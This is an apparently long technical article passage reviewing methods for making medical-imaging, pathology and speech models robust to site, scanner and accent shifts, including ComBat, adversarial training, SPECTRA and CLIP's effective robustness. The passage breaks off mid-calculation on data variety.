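ComBat corrects measurements after the fact, without changing the images or the network. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published it in 2007 for gene-activity data from different laboratory batches, but it works on any list of features, including a foundation model's representation. It assumes that each feature has the form

value = m + b·k + γ + δε

where m is the overall average, k stands for known characteristics of the patient, such as age, and b for their effect. The site adds a constant γ and multiplies the remaining variation ε by δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and reverses the site's part:

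corrected value = (value − m − b·k − γ) / δ + m + b·k

Leaving aside patient characteristics, if the average is 10 and one site adds 3 and doubles the spread, a value of 17 from that site becomes (17 − 10 − 3)/2 + 10, or 12. Estimates from a site with few patients are unreliable, so ComBat pulls each feature's γ and δ towards those typical of the site's other features.

ComBat can remove the effects of disease along with those of the site. Suppose a disease raises a feature by 6 and affects 34% of patients at one hospital and 1% at another. The hospitals' averages then differ by about 2 even if their scanners are identical, and ComBat removes this difference unless its covariates include the diagnosis. Developers can include the diagnosis for their training data but not for new patients, whose diagnoses are unknown. If one hospital supplied all the sick patients and the other all the healthy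 ones, no calculation could separate the effect of the disease from that of the site.

A new hospital must also collect data from a batch of patients before ComBat can estimate the hospital's γ and δ. ComBat adjusts each feature separately, so a classifier might still identify the site from how the features vary together.

### Training against a site classifier

Domain-adversarial training changes the network itself. An encoder turns each image into a representation, from which one classifier predicts the diagnosis and a second predicts the site. The site classifier tries to minimise its own loss, while the encoder minimises

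L(diagnosis) − λ·L(site)

The minus sign rewards the encoder for making the site hard to recognise. Developers implement this sign change with a gradient reversal layer, which leaves the data unchanged on the forward pass and reverses the sign of the gradients on the backward pass (*Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning*, 2025).

Suppose increasing one of the encoder's weights raises the diagnostic loss at a rate of 0.1 and the site loss at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary training would lower the weight. With λ = 0.4, the combined rate is 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1, so adversarial training raises the weight, which makes the diagnosis slightly worse but the site harder to identify. The method needs site labels for all images but diagnoses from only one site, so a hospital could in principle contribute scans without diagnoses.

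Fooling one site classifier doesn't prove that the site information is gone, since a stronger classifier might still find it. Developers can check by training a new site classifier on the finished representations. But even perfect matching is not enough for a correct diagnosis. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single measurement, which could represent two hospitals:

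| | Range of values | Sick patients | After the encoder | Sick patients after the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | −1 to 0 | Above −0.5 | 0 to 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Hospital B | 1 to 2 | Below 1.5 | 0 to 1 | Below 0.5 |

Before encoding, the rule "sick if between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for every patient. The encoder adds 1 to the values at hospital A and subtracts 1 from those at hospital B. This makes the two distributions identical, but each encoded value now means sick at one hospital and healthy at the other. Any rule applied to both hospitals is therefore wrong about each value at exactly one of them, so its two error rates sum to 100%.

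Zhao and colleagues also applied domain-adversarial training to three collections of handwritten or photographed digits whose digit frequencies differ. Accuracy on the new collection peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the training collection kept rising. A developer without labels from the new collection would not see the decline.

### The limit when disease rates differ

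Different disease rates impose a limit on any method that makes the representations identically distributed at two sites. In the 2018 pneumonia study, 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images had a positive label. If the representations have the same distribution at both hospitals, a classifier that uses them flags the same share q of images at both. If a share p of images is positive, the classifier must get at least |p − q| of them wrong, because each correct decision adds equally to the flagged and the positive images, or to neither. Therefore

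error(Mount Sinai) + error(NIH) ≥ |0.342 − q| + |0.012 − q| ≥ 0.342 − 0.012 = 0.33

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this for any encoder and classifier. If the classifier flags 10% of images at each hospital, for example, it wrongly clears at least 24.2% of images at Mount Sinai and wrongly flags at least 8.8% at NIH. Whatever percentage it flags, at least one hospital must have an error rate of 16.5% or more, a consequence that *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also describes.

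The limit is severe in this case. A classifier that calls every image negative is useless, but its error rates of 34.2% and 1.2% sum to 0.354, and a perfectly matched model can do only slightly better. With partial matching that lets the flagged shares differ by 0.2, the minimum sum falls to 0.13.

The limit also assumes that the hospitals share one cut-off. Suppose a model gives scores with the same distribution at both hospitals and ranks patients perfectly within each. Mount Sinai could flag its top 34.2% and NIH its top 1.2%, with no errors. But each hospital would need to know its own disease rate, and the same score would mean a different risk at each.

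### Matching within each class

A better aim is to match sick patients with sick patients and healthy ones with healthy ones. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, write this condition as

p(z | y) at hospital A = p(z | y) at hospital B, for each class y

where z is the representation. The overall distributions can then differ because the classes occur in different proportions. A perfect classifier meets this condition while flagging 34.2% of images at one hospital and 1.2% at the other, so the minimum error of 0.33 disappears. The team also proves an upper limit. If a classifier gets at most 5% of either class wrong at hospital A, its overall error rates at the two hospitals sum to at most 10%.

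Direct matching within classes requires diagnoses from both hospitals, which developers often lack. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead estimate the disease rate at the new hospital from the model's predictions. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at hospital A, and 17% of all patients at hospital B. If B's disease rate is p,

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.17

so p is 10%. If half of A's patients are sick, the method gives A's sick patients a weight of 0.2 and its healthy ones a weight of 1.8, then matches this weighted group with B's unlabelled patients.

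The estimate is correct only if the model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate at B, which is close to what the matching is meant to achieve. If the model catches only 60% of B's sick patients, it flags 15% of all patients and the estimated disease rate drops to 7%. Even if the estimated rate is right, matching the weighted groups guarantees that each class matches only under further conditions, such as the two classes occupying separate regions of the representation. The disease must also look alike at both hospitals. If one hospital treats more severe pneumonia, forcing its cases to match the other's may discard information about severity.

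Developers can't have both kinds of matching. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that the overall difference between two groups splits into three parts:

overall difference = p_A·(difference among the sick) + (1 − p_A)·(difference among the healthy) + (p_A − p_B)·(difference between sick and healthy)

If the first two parts and the overall difference are all zero, the last part must also be zero. When disease rates differ by 0.33, this is possible only if the representation doesn't distinguish sick from healthy patients. A useful representation must therefore contain some information about the hospital through its disease rate, so developers shouldn't aim to reduce the site classifier's accuracy to chance. Smola and Smola also show that approximate matching can keep some of the useful information, but less of it as the disease rates differ more.

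### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a different condition in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019): the best final classifier should be the same in every training domain. Their practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss R at each hospital:

total loss = sum over hospitals of [R + λ(dR/dw)²], with the slope taken at w = 1

Here w multiplies the model's output. If the slope is zero at every hospital, making the outputs slightly larger or smaller wouldn't improve the predictions at any of them. Suppose a model relies on a mark that predicts disease strongly at one hospital and weakly at another. The best multiplier might be 1.6 at the first and 0.4 at the second, so the slope at w = 1 isn't zero and the model is penalized. Relying on a feature that has the same relation to disease everywhere adds no penalty.

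The method can't reject a shortcut that works equally well at every training hospital, such as a chest drain that reveals a collapsed lung. It can also reject a genuine sign of disease if disease rates differ between hospitals. In the first section's X-ray example, the same shadow meant an 89% chance of disease in one clinic and 47% in another, so no single classifier was best for both. If the developer knows the labels, weighting the cases to equalise the disease rates would solve this.

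The training hospitals also have to differ enough to expose the shortcuts. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that even in a simple linear setting, invariant risk minimization can fail unless there are more training domains than independent shortcut features. A foundation model's representation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and most medical datasets come from only a few hospitals, so the shortcut features may outnumber the hospitals.

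### What happened in fair comparisons

By 2020 researchers had proposed many such methods but had tested them with different networks and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared them under equal conditions, using a new test suite called DomainBed. The suite has seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object. Each method trained a model on all but one of a dataset's domains, and the model was then tested on the one left out.

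Plain training on the pooled data did about as well as the specialised methods, none of which beat it by more than a percentage point on average. The comparison also showed that results depend heavily on the choice of settings. A developer who tunes a method on images from the test domain uses information that would not be available for a new hospital.

Later tests on tissue images were similarly discouraging to those in DomainBed, which did not include medical scans. In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues tested models on lymph-node image patches from a hospital that was not in the training data. Accuracy averaged about 70% with plain training and 64% with invariant risk minimisation, though it varied greatly between runs. Kömen and colleagues later tried domain-adversarial training and feature correction on pathology foundation models. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models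 for computational pathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) describes the gains from such efforts as generally limited.

These methods use only the site each image came from, which isn't enough to separate technical differences between sites from biological ones. Scanning the same slide on two machines removes much of that ambiguity.

### Fine-tuning on matched slides

SPECTRA, which *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduced in November 2026, trains foundation models on matched patches from PLISM, the collection of the same tissues under different stains and scanners. Each training step draws two combinations of scanner and stain and 900 tissue locations, which gives 1,800 patches. For each patch under one combination, the model has to find the patch from the same location among the 900 under the other. The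 loss for patch i is

loss = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between patch i and candidate j, and τ is 0.07. With only two candidates, a similarity of 0.8 for the right one and 0.7 for the wrong one gives the right one a probability of 81% and a loss of 0.21. Equal similarities would give a loss of 0.69.

All the candidates for a patch have the same scanner and stain, so the model can't find the match by recognising either and has to use the tissue. The full loss also adjusts the weight of candidates that show similar tissue, though this made little difference to robustness. SPECTRA trains only adapters, which are 2.7% to 4.4% of the size of the original network, and needs no diagnoses.

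The robustness index, which measures whether tissue type or medical centre determines a patch's neighbours, rose for all seven models. It went from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. The team used this same index, measured every 50 steps, to decide when to stop training, so the final values are somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small compared with Phikon-v2's gain, because its index was between 0.802 and 0.824 at a fixed step, 750, in separate runs with larger batches.

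The matching test on PLISM has a different problem. It used scanners and stains held out of training, but their images showed the same tissue locations as the training images. When the stain changed, models found the right patch in 88% to 93% of trials, up from 56% to 83%. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity with the tissue, so the test doesn't show how well the matching would work on new patients.

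Results on other datasets avoid both problems. The AUC on 38 classification tasks from CPTAC, a public cancer collection, rose by 0.009 to 0.038 depending on the model, but probabilities became less well calibrated on average for four of the seven models. On one dataset derived from TCGA, performance fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The experiments don't show whether the models lost a shortcut, useful biological information or both, because each of TCGA's source codes stands for one institution and one cancer type.

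### A similar result from an undisclosed recipe

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) had reported similar gains in July in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned ten models and raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. The table compares the five models that both teams tested.

| Model | Index before | After SPECTRA | After Filiot and colleagues' method |
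|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.909 | 0.918 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.906 | 0.917 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.907 | 0.908 |

Filiot and colleagues released two of the fine-tuned models but not the training objective, the data or the code. Other researchers can test those two models, but can't reproduce the method or check how the training data relate to the tests. They do state that none of the five centres in Camelyon, one of the test datasets, contributed to the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning doesn't help every model equally. On Camelyon, it raised Phikon-v2's index from 0.019 to 0.702, but raised that of its predecessor, Phikon, only from 0.011 to 0.244.

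The paper also reports a 43% increase in performance, but this figure is calculated from positions in a ranking of 20 models. The underlying scores changed much less, with the average across 63 whole-slide tasks rising from 54.9% to 56.6%. All ten models improved on this measure, which is good evidence that the added robustness did not reduce their general usefulness.

### Penalising different predictions for the same slide

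Henriksen and colleagues left the foundation models unchanged and trained the diagnostic models on top of them differently. This is the study of 27,042 slides that found more robust predictions despite traces of the scanner in the representations. Its loss compares two scans of the same slide:

loss = L(task) + w·[contrastive loss + (s₁ − s₂)²]

The contrastive loss is similar to SPECTRA's, but it pushes apart patches from different patients. The last term compares the final predictions s₁ and s₂. Scores of 0.7 and 0.4 add 0.09 to the bracket, while equal scores add nothing. A model that gave every slide the same score would also make this term zero, but the task loss prevents that.

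The team trained models to predict survival in bowel cancer from scans made on two machines, then tested them on slides from over 2,800 other patients. For each patient, they had one slide scanned on up to five machines in Norway and another section of the tumour prepared and scanned in the UK. With ordinary training, two versions of the same patient's slide received the same classification in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the foundation model. With the extra losses, agreement was above 93% for six of the eight foundation models. The team had used slides from all five Norwegian machines to choose its settings, so those machines were not entirely new to the models. The British slides were a stricter test because they came from a different laboratory and different scanners.

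The extra losses also improved accuracy in most cases. In a second task, predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the average AUC with Virchow2 rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and agreement between scans from 80% to 97%. The team suggests that the models had to rely more on biology once they could no longer use technical differences.

Most of the gain in robustness came from the penalty on predictions. The contrastive loss alone had modest and inconsistent effects, probably because later layers can amplify small technical differences that remain in the representation. This is a reason to test the final diagnosis as well as the robustness index.

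The weight w needs tuning, because the best value ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the foundation model and the task, and too high a weight lowered accuracy. Training also needs slides scanned twice, which is expensive, though the finished model needs only one scan per slide. For 61 Japanese patients with only one scan each, Henriksen and colleagues made the second version by heavily distorting the first. They expect that such artificial pairs alone could work, but less well than real ones.

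### Fine-tuning on accented speech

Exact pairs are not available for accents, because two speakers never produce the same recording in the way that two scanners can image the same slide. The most direct alternative is to continue training a recogniser on transcribed speech from the people who will use it. *Advancing STT for Low-Resource Real-World Speech* (2025) describes this approach for Swiss German broadcasts. Recognition improved for all the dialects in the training data, although some stations supplied less than 2 hours of speech and others more than 11. Adding a second collection of separately recorded sentences helped only slightly. The paper concludes that extra data help only if the recording conditions resemble those in which the recogniser will be used.

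Fine-tuning a recogniser on one kind of speech can make it worse at others, but the word error rate (WER) may exaggerate the loss. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), versions of Whisper fine-tuned on British regional speech had a higher WER on general recordings than the original Whisper. Some of the added errors were only differences in style, such as "5th January" in place of "the 5th of January". Others were real mistakes, though the fine-tuned models also avoided some of the original's mistakes.

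Sometimes only the recogniser's choice of language needs correcting. Multilingual recognisers first guess which language is being spoken, and can mistake Singaporean English for Malay or Tamil. The rest of the transcript is then likely to be wrong. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (Feng, Tan and Pilanci, 2026) trains a small classifier on the encoder's representations to make this guess and pass it to the decoder. The classifier identified the language with 97% to 98% accuracy in tests with little training data. The paper also proves that the guess can't change if the representation moves by less than a distance that can be calculated from the classifier's weights. But nobody knows in advance how far a new accent will move the representation. The classifier also can't help when the recogniser has the right language but gets a vowel wrong.

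### Removing accent information

Domain-adversarial training works for speech in the same way as for scans, with an accent classifier in place of the site classifier. *ROMPAR* (2026) applies it to Romanian with three opposing classifiers:

total loss = L(transcription) − λ₁L(age) − λ₂L(dialect) − λ₃L(gender)

The weights λ can change during training. The limit that applies when disease rates differ also applies to speech, because dialects differ in vocabulary as well as accent. If "nowt" is common in Newcastle and rare elsewhere, a representation with the same distribution for speakers from Newcastle and elsewhere can't preserve every word.

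Accent cues are also unevenly spread over a recording. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, points out that ordinary gradient reversal treats every moment of speech alike and can therefore miss cues concentrated in a few places. *Accent-Invariant Automatic Speech Recognition via Saliency-Driven Spectrogram Masking* (2025) proposes using an accent classifier to find the parts of the spectrogram that most influence the classifier's decision, masking the strongest ones, and training the recogniser on both the original and the masked versions. This forces the recogniser to use other evidence, but masking may also remove information it needs, because a vowel that reveals the accent may also distinguish "sale" from "seal".

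In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) change the representation without retraining the model. They calculate the average difference between the encoder's representations of accented and standard speech, then shift the representation of new speech along that direction. They found that accent information is concentrated in a narrow band of the encoder's middle layers, so developers know where to apply the shift. However, an average shift may not suit every word. In Newcastle English, Rev AI mistook "say" for "see" and "see" for "say".

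### Synthetic accents

Synthetic speech could provide the same words in the same voice with different accents, which real recordings lack. *CrossAccent-TTS* (2026) describes a speech generator designed to separate accent from voice. It uses gradient reversal to remove accent information from its representation of the speaker, then adds a chosen accent as a separate input.

*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen speech recognition models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on street names. The models got an average of 44% of the names wrong when people in the US said short phrases such as "I'm on Geary". When the researchers calculated where a taxi would go, the errors in distance were twice as large for people whose primary language was not English as for primary English speakers.

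The team first tried to clone the voices of accented speakers, but the generator replaced a German accent with an American one. They then exploited this tendency by generating an Italian sentence that contained an English street name. The generator pronounced the name with Italian sounds, and they kept only the audio of the name. Repeating this in 16 languages gave fewer than 1,000 recordings, on which they fine-tuned a small version of Whisper.

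According to the paper's abstract, accuracy rose by nearly 60%, relative to the original model, for people whose primary language was not English. But the figures in the results section are 116% for that group and 60% for multilingual speakers. A relative gain of 60% would mean, for example, a rise from 40% of names correct to 64%.

Much of the improvement may come from learning the street names rather than the accents. When the team trained on street names that weren't in the test, overall accuracy changed little. Recognition still improved most for the speakers the original model had served worst, but they also had the most room for improvement. Training on one language's sounds did not particularly help speakers of that language, and using all 16 languages worked better than using any one. A taxi company that can download a city's street list could use synthetic speech to improve recognition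 of those names cheaply, but the results don't show that synthetic speech can make a recogniser robust to accents in general.

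## Whether larger and more varied training data gives robustness

Developers can train a model on so much varied data that few hospitals, cities or accents are new to it, instead of teaching it to ignore particular differences. But larger datasets also make models more accurate on ordinary test data, so a better score on shifted data doesn't by itself show that a model has become more robust.

### Effective robustness

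Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that separates the two:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(accuracy on ordinary test data)

Here β is the accuracy under shift predicted by a line fitted to ordinary models. Researchers fit the line to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy of p, because a line fitted to the accuracies themselves could predict values above 100%.

Suppose a shift halves the odds that an ordinary model answers correctly. Model A is right on 80% of ordinary images and 75% of shifted ones. Its odds on ordinary images are 4 to 1, so an ordinary model with the same score would have odds of 2 to 1 on shifted images, or 67% accuracy. A's effective robustness is the difference, 8 points. Model B is right on 90% of ordinary images and 76% of shifted ones, so it is slightly more accurate than A under shift. But its odds of 9 to 1 would fall to 4.5 to 1 in an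 ordinary model, or 82% accuracy, so its effective robustness is −6 points.

A bad model can also have high effective robustness. Take a model on the line, with accuracies of 80% without shift and 67% under shift, and replace half its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes. Its accuracies fall to about 40% and 33%. The line predicts 25% under shift for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 40%, so the guesses have added 8 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy under shift compared with the unaltered model, here −33 points.

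### Results up to 2021

Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. One of their natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by closely following the procedure for the original ImageNet test set. Excluding models trained on ImageNet in the standard way, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on synthetic corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness on adversarial attacks. Some augmentation did help with other natural shifts. AugMix combined with a second method gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

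More training data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line that predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it, but a network trained on 300 million images at Google was 0.2 points below it. Networks trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images per class, or on only 125 of its classes, were less accurate but stayed on the line.

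*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 models and several other kinds of image. The line explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on satellite images from later years and 99% on small photographs with synthetic fog. Neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, fell on the same line. Longer training or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not above it.

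### Why more of the same data stays on the line

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds with centres at μ and −μ and a spread of σ. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, is right with probability

accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / σ)

where Φ(s) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below s. The shift moves the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction and β is now just a number, and changes the spread to γσ. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero and

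accuracy under shift ≈ Φ((α/γ) · θ·μ / σ)

The shift therefore multiplies the number inside Φ by the same factor for every classifier. If the factor is 0.7, a classifier with accuracy Φ(2) = 97.7% falls to Φ(1.4) = 91.9%, and one with accuracy Φ(1) = 84.1% falls to Φ(0.7) = 75.8%.

In this model, more examples from the same source help the classifier find μ, which raises both accuracies. They contain no information about Δ, so they can't move the classifier above the line. More varied data, with examples from other sources, might contain that information.

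Varied training data doesn't always contain the information a model needs. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on shifted data for satellite images, but followed a different line for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which would help with a camera in a new place but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

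### Hospitals without a line

The relationship did not hold for tissue slides from a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't make the results more predictable, and strong augmentation reduced the variation without removing it. A hospital therefore can't use high accuracy at the training hospitals to estimate how well such a model will do on its own slides. Effective robustness also has little meaning here, because there is no linear trend to measure it against.

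Random noise was another exception when it was equally strong in every direction. The line then explained 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise's pattern of variation matched that of the images.

Models that are more accurate on ordinary data can even be less accurate under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and nuisance features together can be enough to reverse the usual positive correlation between the two accuracies. Both are common in medicine, where software often extracts labels from reports, which introduces errors, and the images carry traces of the scanner.

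### CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP was the first model to score far above the line on many natural shifts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its two parts, an image network and a text network, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. Training brings the representation of each image close to that of its own text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and chooses the closest. This is called zero-shot use, because the model needs no labelled examples from the dataset it is tested on.

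CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on seven natural shifts by up to 75%. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6.

Most of this advantage disappeared when OpenAI trained a classifier on CLIP's representations with ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet. It fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and by 3.8 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects against random backgrounds and from varied viewpoints. A hospital that adapts a general model to its own images may likewise improve results there without improving them elsewhere.

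### Whisper

OpenAI repeated the approach for speech with Whisper, which it trained on a broad mix of recordings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) compares Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained to transcribe LibriSpeech audiobooks. The two had the same word error rate (WER) on clean LibriSpeech recordings, so any difference on other recordings reflects effective robustness. The table gives the WER in per cent.

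| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper Large v2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean recordings | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Switchboard, telephone conversations | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| CORAAL, African American English | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| AMI, meetings with a distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| Average of 13 sets other than clean LibriSpeech | 29.3 | 12.8 |

Model size can't explain the difference. The smallest Whisper model, with only 39 million parameters, had a WER of 6.7% on clean LibriSpeech but did about as well on the other sets as the best model trained on LibriSpeech. However, OpenAI wrote its rules for standardising transcripts partly by looking for harmless differences that raised Whisper's WER. It applied the same rules to both models, but the rules may suit Whisper better.

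The same paper shows that the reported amount of data can be misleading. Whisper translated Welsh into English poorly, although its training set supposedly contained 9,000 hours of Welsh translation data. Most of that data was English speech that software had mistaken for Welsh.

### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier image models in several ways at once, so its robustness could come from the variety of its training images, from learning with language instead of fixed labels, or from training on images that resembled the test images.

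Fang and colleagues tested whether training with language improves robustness by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network to match the images with this text, as CLIP does, and another to predict the usual class labels. Both fell close to the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on shifted test sets. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

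They then removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone. For labels, they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and kept the 11% of images whose captions matched exactly one. The resulting classifier had similar effective robustness to a CLIP model trained on the same collection. It was right on 35.7% of ImageNet images and 18.8% of shifted ones, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

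Changing the phrases used for classification raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does in the earlier example. Networks trained on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training images matters most, and that language helps indirectly because it lets developers use captioned images from the web without sorting them into classes.

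The evidence against language supervision as a source of robustness is weaker at large scale. With the original captions, the networks in the first experiment reached at most about 32% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76% for OpenAI's best zero-shot model, so the experiment would have missed a benefit that appears only in stronger models. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that language supervision does improve robustness, and notes that dataset size, content, filtering, loss and label type usually change together.

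Other work supports the data-based explanation. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) reports that changing the source of the pretraining data can change effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites a model trained without language that matched CLIP's effective robustness, and a finding that enlarging the pretraining set doesn't necessarily improve robustness.

### Test-like images in the training data

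OpenAI searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images. On average it found matches for 3.2% of a test set, and the largest resulting gain in accuracy was 0.6 points. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders can't check these results because the training data are not public. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) cites an independent experiment in which CLIP remained strongly robust after researchers removed training images similar to the test images.

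Such experiments make it unlikely that test images copied into the training data explain the result. They are weaker evidence against the broader explanation that CLIP trained on similar images. The web contains many sketches, so a test on sketches may not be much of a shift for CLIP even if none of the test sketches appeared in training.

CLIP's results on handwritten digits support this broader version. Its training data contained almost no images like those in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and its accuracy on MNIST was 88%, lower than that of a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. OpenAI's paper concludes that CLIP "tries to circumvent the problem" of brittle generalisation by making all data familiar. The paper also reports that CLIP's accuracy can be near chance on tasks unlikely to occur in its training data, such as judging the distance to the nearest car in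 a photograph.

The gains also depended on the type of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms that CLIP was more robust than standard models on natural shifts but finds that it was generally no more robust on the benchmark's other shifts.

### Multimodal models in 2026

Current multimodal models, which give text answers to questions about images, are trained on far more varied data than ImageNet models but can still fail under distribution shift. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models with strong results on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images or with unusual lighting and viewpoints. *RemoteShield* (2026), which covers satellite and aerial images, reviews evidence that rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change the answer.

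These accounts are general, and many of the robustness tests they describe use corrupted or altered images. Taori and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that such tests predict performance at a new hospital. Effective robustness is also harder to measure for these models, because it requires a reference test with data like the model's training data, and outsiders often don't know what that training data was. A hospital can avoid part of this problem by testing on unpublished scans made after the model's training ended.

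### More data and more variety on the road and in speech

For driving models, the variety of places in the training data mattered more than the hours of recording. Pretraining on unlabelled street scenes also reduced the performance loss in a new city far more than pretraining on everyday photographs did. In speech recognition, performance gaps between accents persisted through four years of new systems.

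Whisper's results suggest one reason for the persistent gaps. Across languages, its WER halved for every 16-fold increase in training data, which means that

WER ≈ c / D^(1/4)

where D is the number of hours in that language and c is a constant. Suppose the same rule held for accents, and one accent had 16 times as much training data as another. The WER for the rarer accent would be twice as high. If a developer then collected 16 times as much of everything, the error rates might fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%, but the second would still be twice the first. Only a larger share of the rarer accent would narrow the relative gap. Whisper's developers measured this rule for languages, and some, including Korean and Hebrew, did worse than it predicts, so it is at best a rough guide to accents.

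### Slides, variety and parameters in pathology

Pathology provides the most direct test of scale, because researchers have measured the robustness of many models trained on different amounts of data. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the rank correlation between training set size and robustness in the PathoROB preprint was 0.692. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* still found robustness deficits in all 20 models. The correlation is fairly strong, but models trained on more slides often have more varied slides and more parameters too, so the number of slides alone may not explain it.

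Ebbert and Della Corte list the sizes of several models alongside their scores on the earlier version of the robustness index. A score above 1 means that biological features outweigh those of the medical centre.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Earlier robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 86 million | 40 million patches | 0.84 |
| Phikon-v2 | 300 million | 460 million patches | 0.74 |
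| UNI | 307 million | 100,000 slides | 0.88 |
| UNI2 | about 632 million | over 350,000 slides | 0.93 |
| Virchow | 632 million | 1.5 million slides | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 3.1 million slides | 1.20 |

Phikon-v2 was trained on over 11 times as many patches as Phikon and has more than three times as many parameters, yet it scored lower. UNI came close to Virchow's score with a fifteenth of the slides and half the parameters. Virchow2 is the best evidence for using more data, since it has the same architecture as Virchow but was trained on twice as many slides.

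However, Virchow2's slides were also more varied. The supplement to *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* gives a diversity score, roughly the chance that two randomly chosen training items belong to different categories. It was 0.86 for Virchow, 0.92 for Virchow2 and 0.93 for UNI. The study suggests that diversity matters more than volume, but it measured performance on diagnostic tasks, and the score may not reflect how many laboratories or scanners the slides came from. In Ebbert and Della Corte's prostate test, Virchow2 was slightly less accurate than Virchow on new slides, despite its higher diversity score.

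A short calculation shows why variety can matter more than volume. Suppose a developer estimates the average of some feature, such as the darkness of nuclei, from N patches spread evenly over m slides. The variance of the estimate is

variance = B/m + W/N

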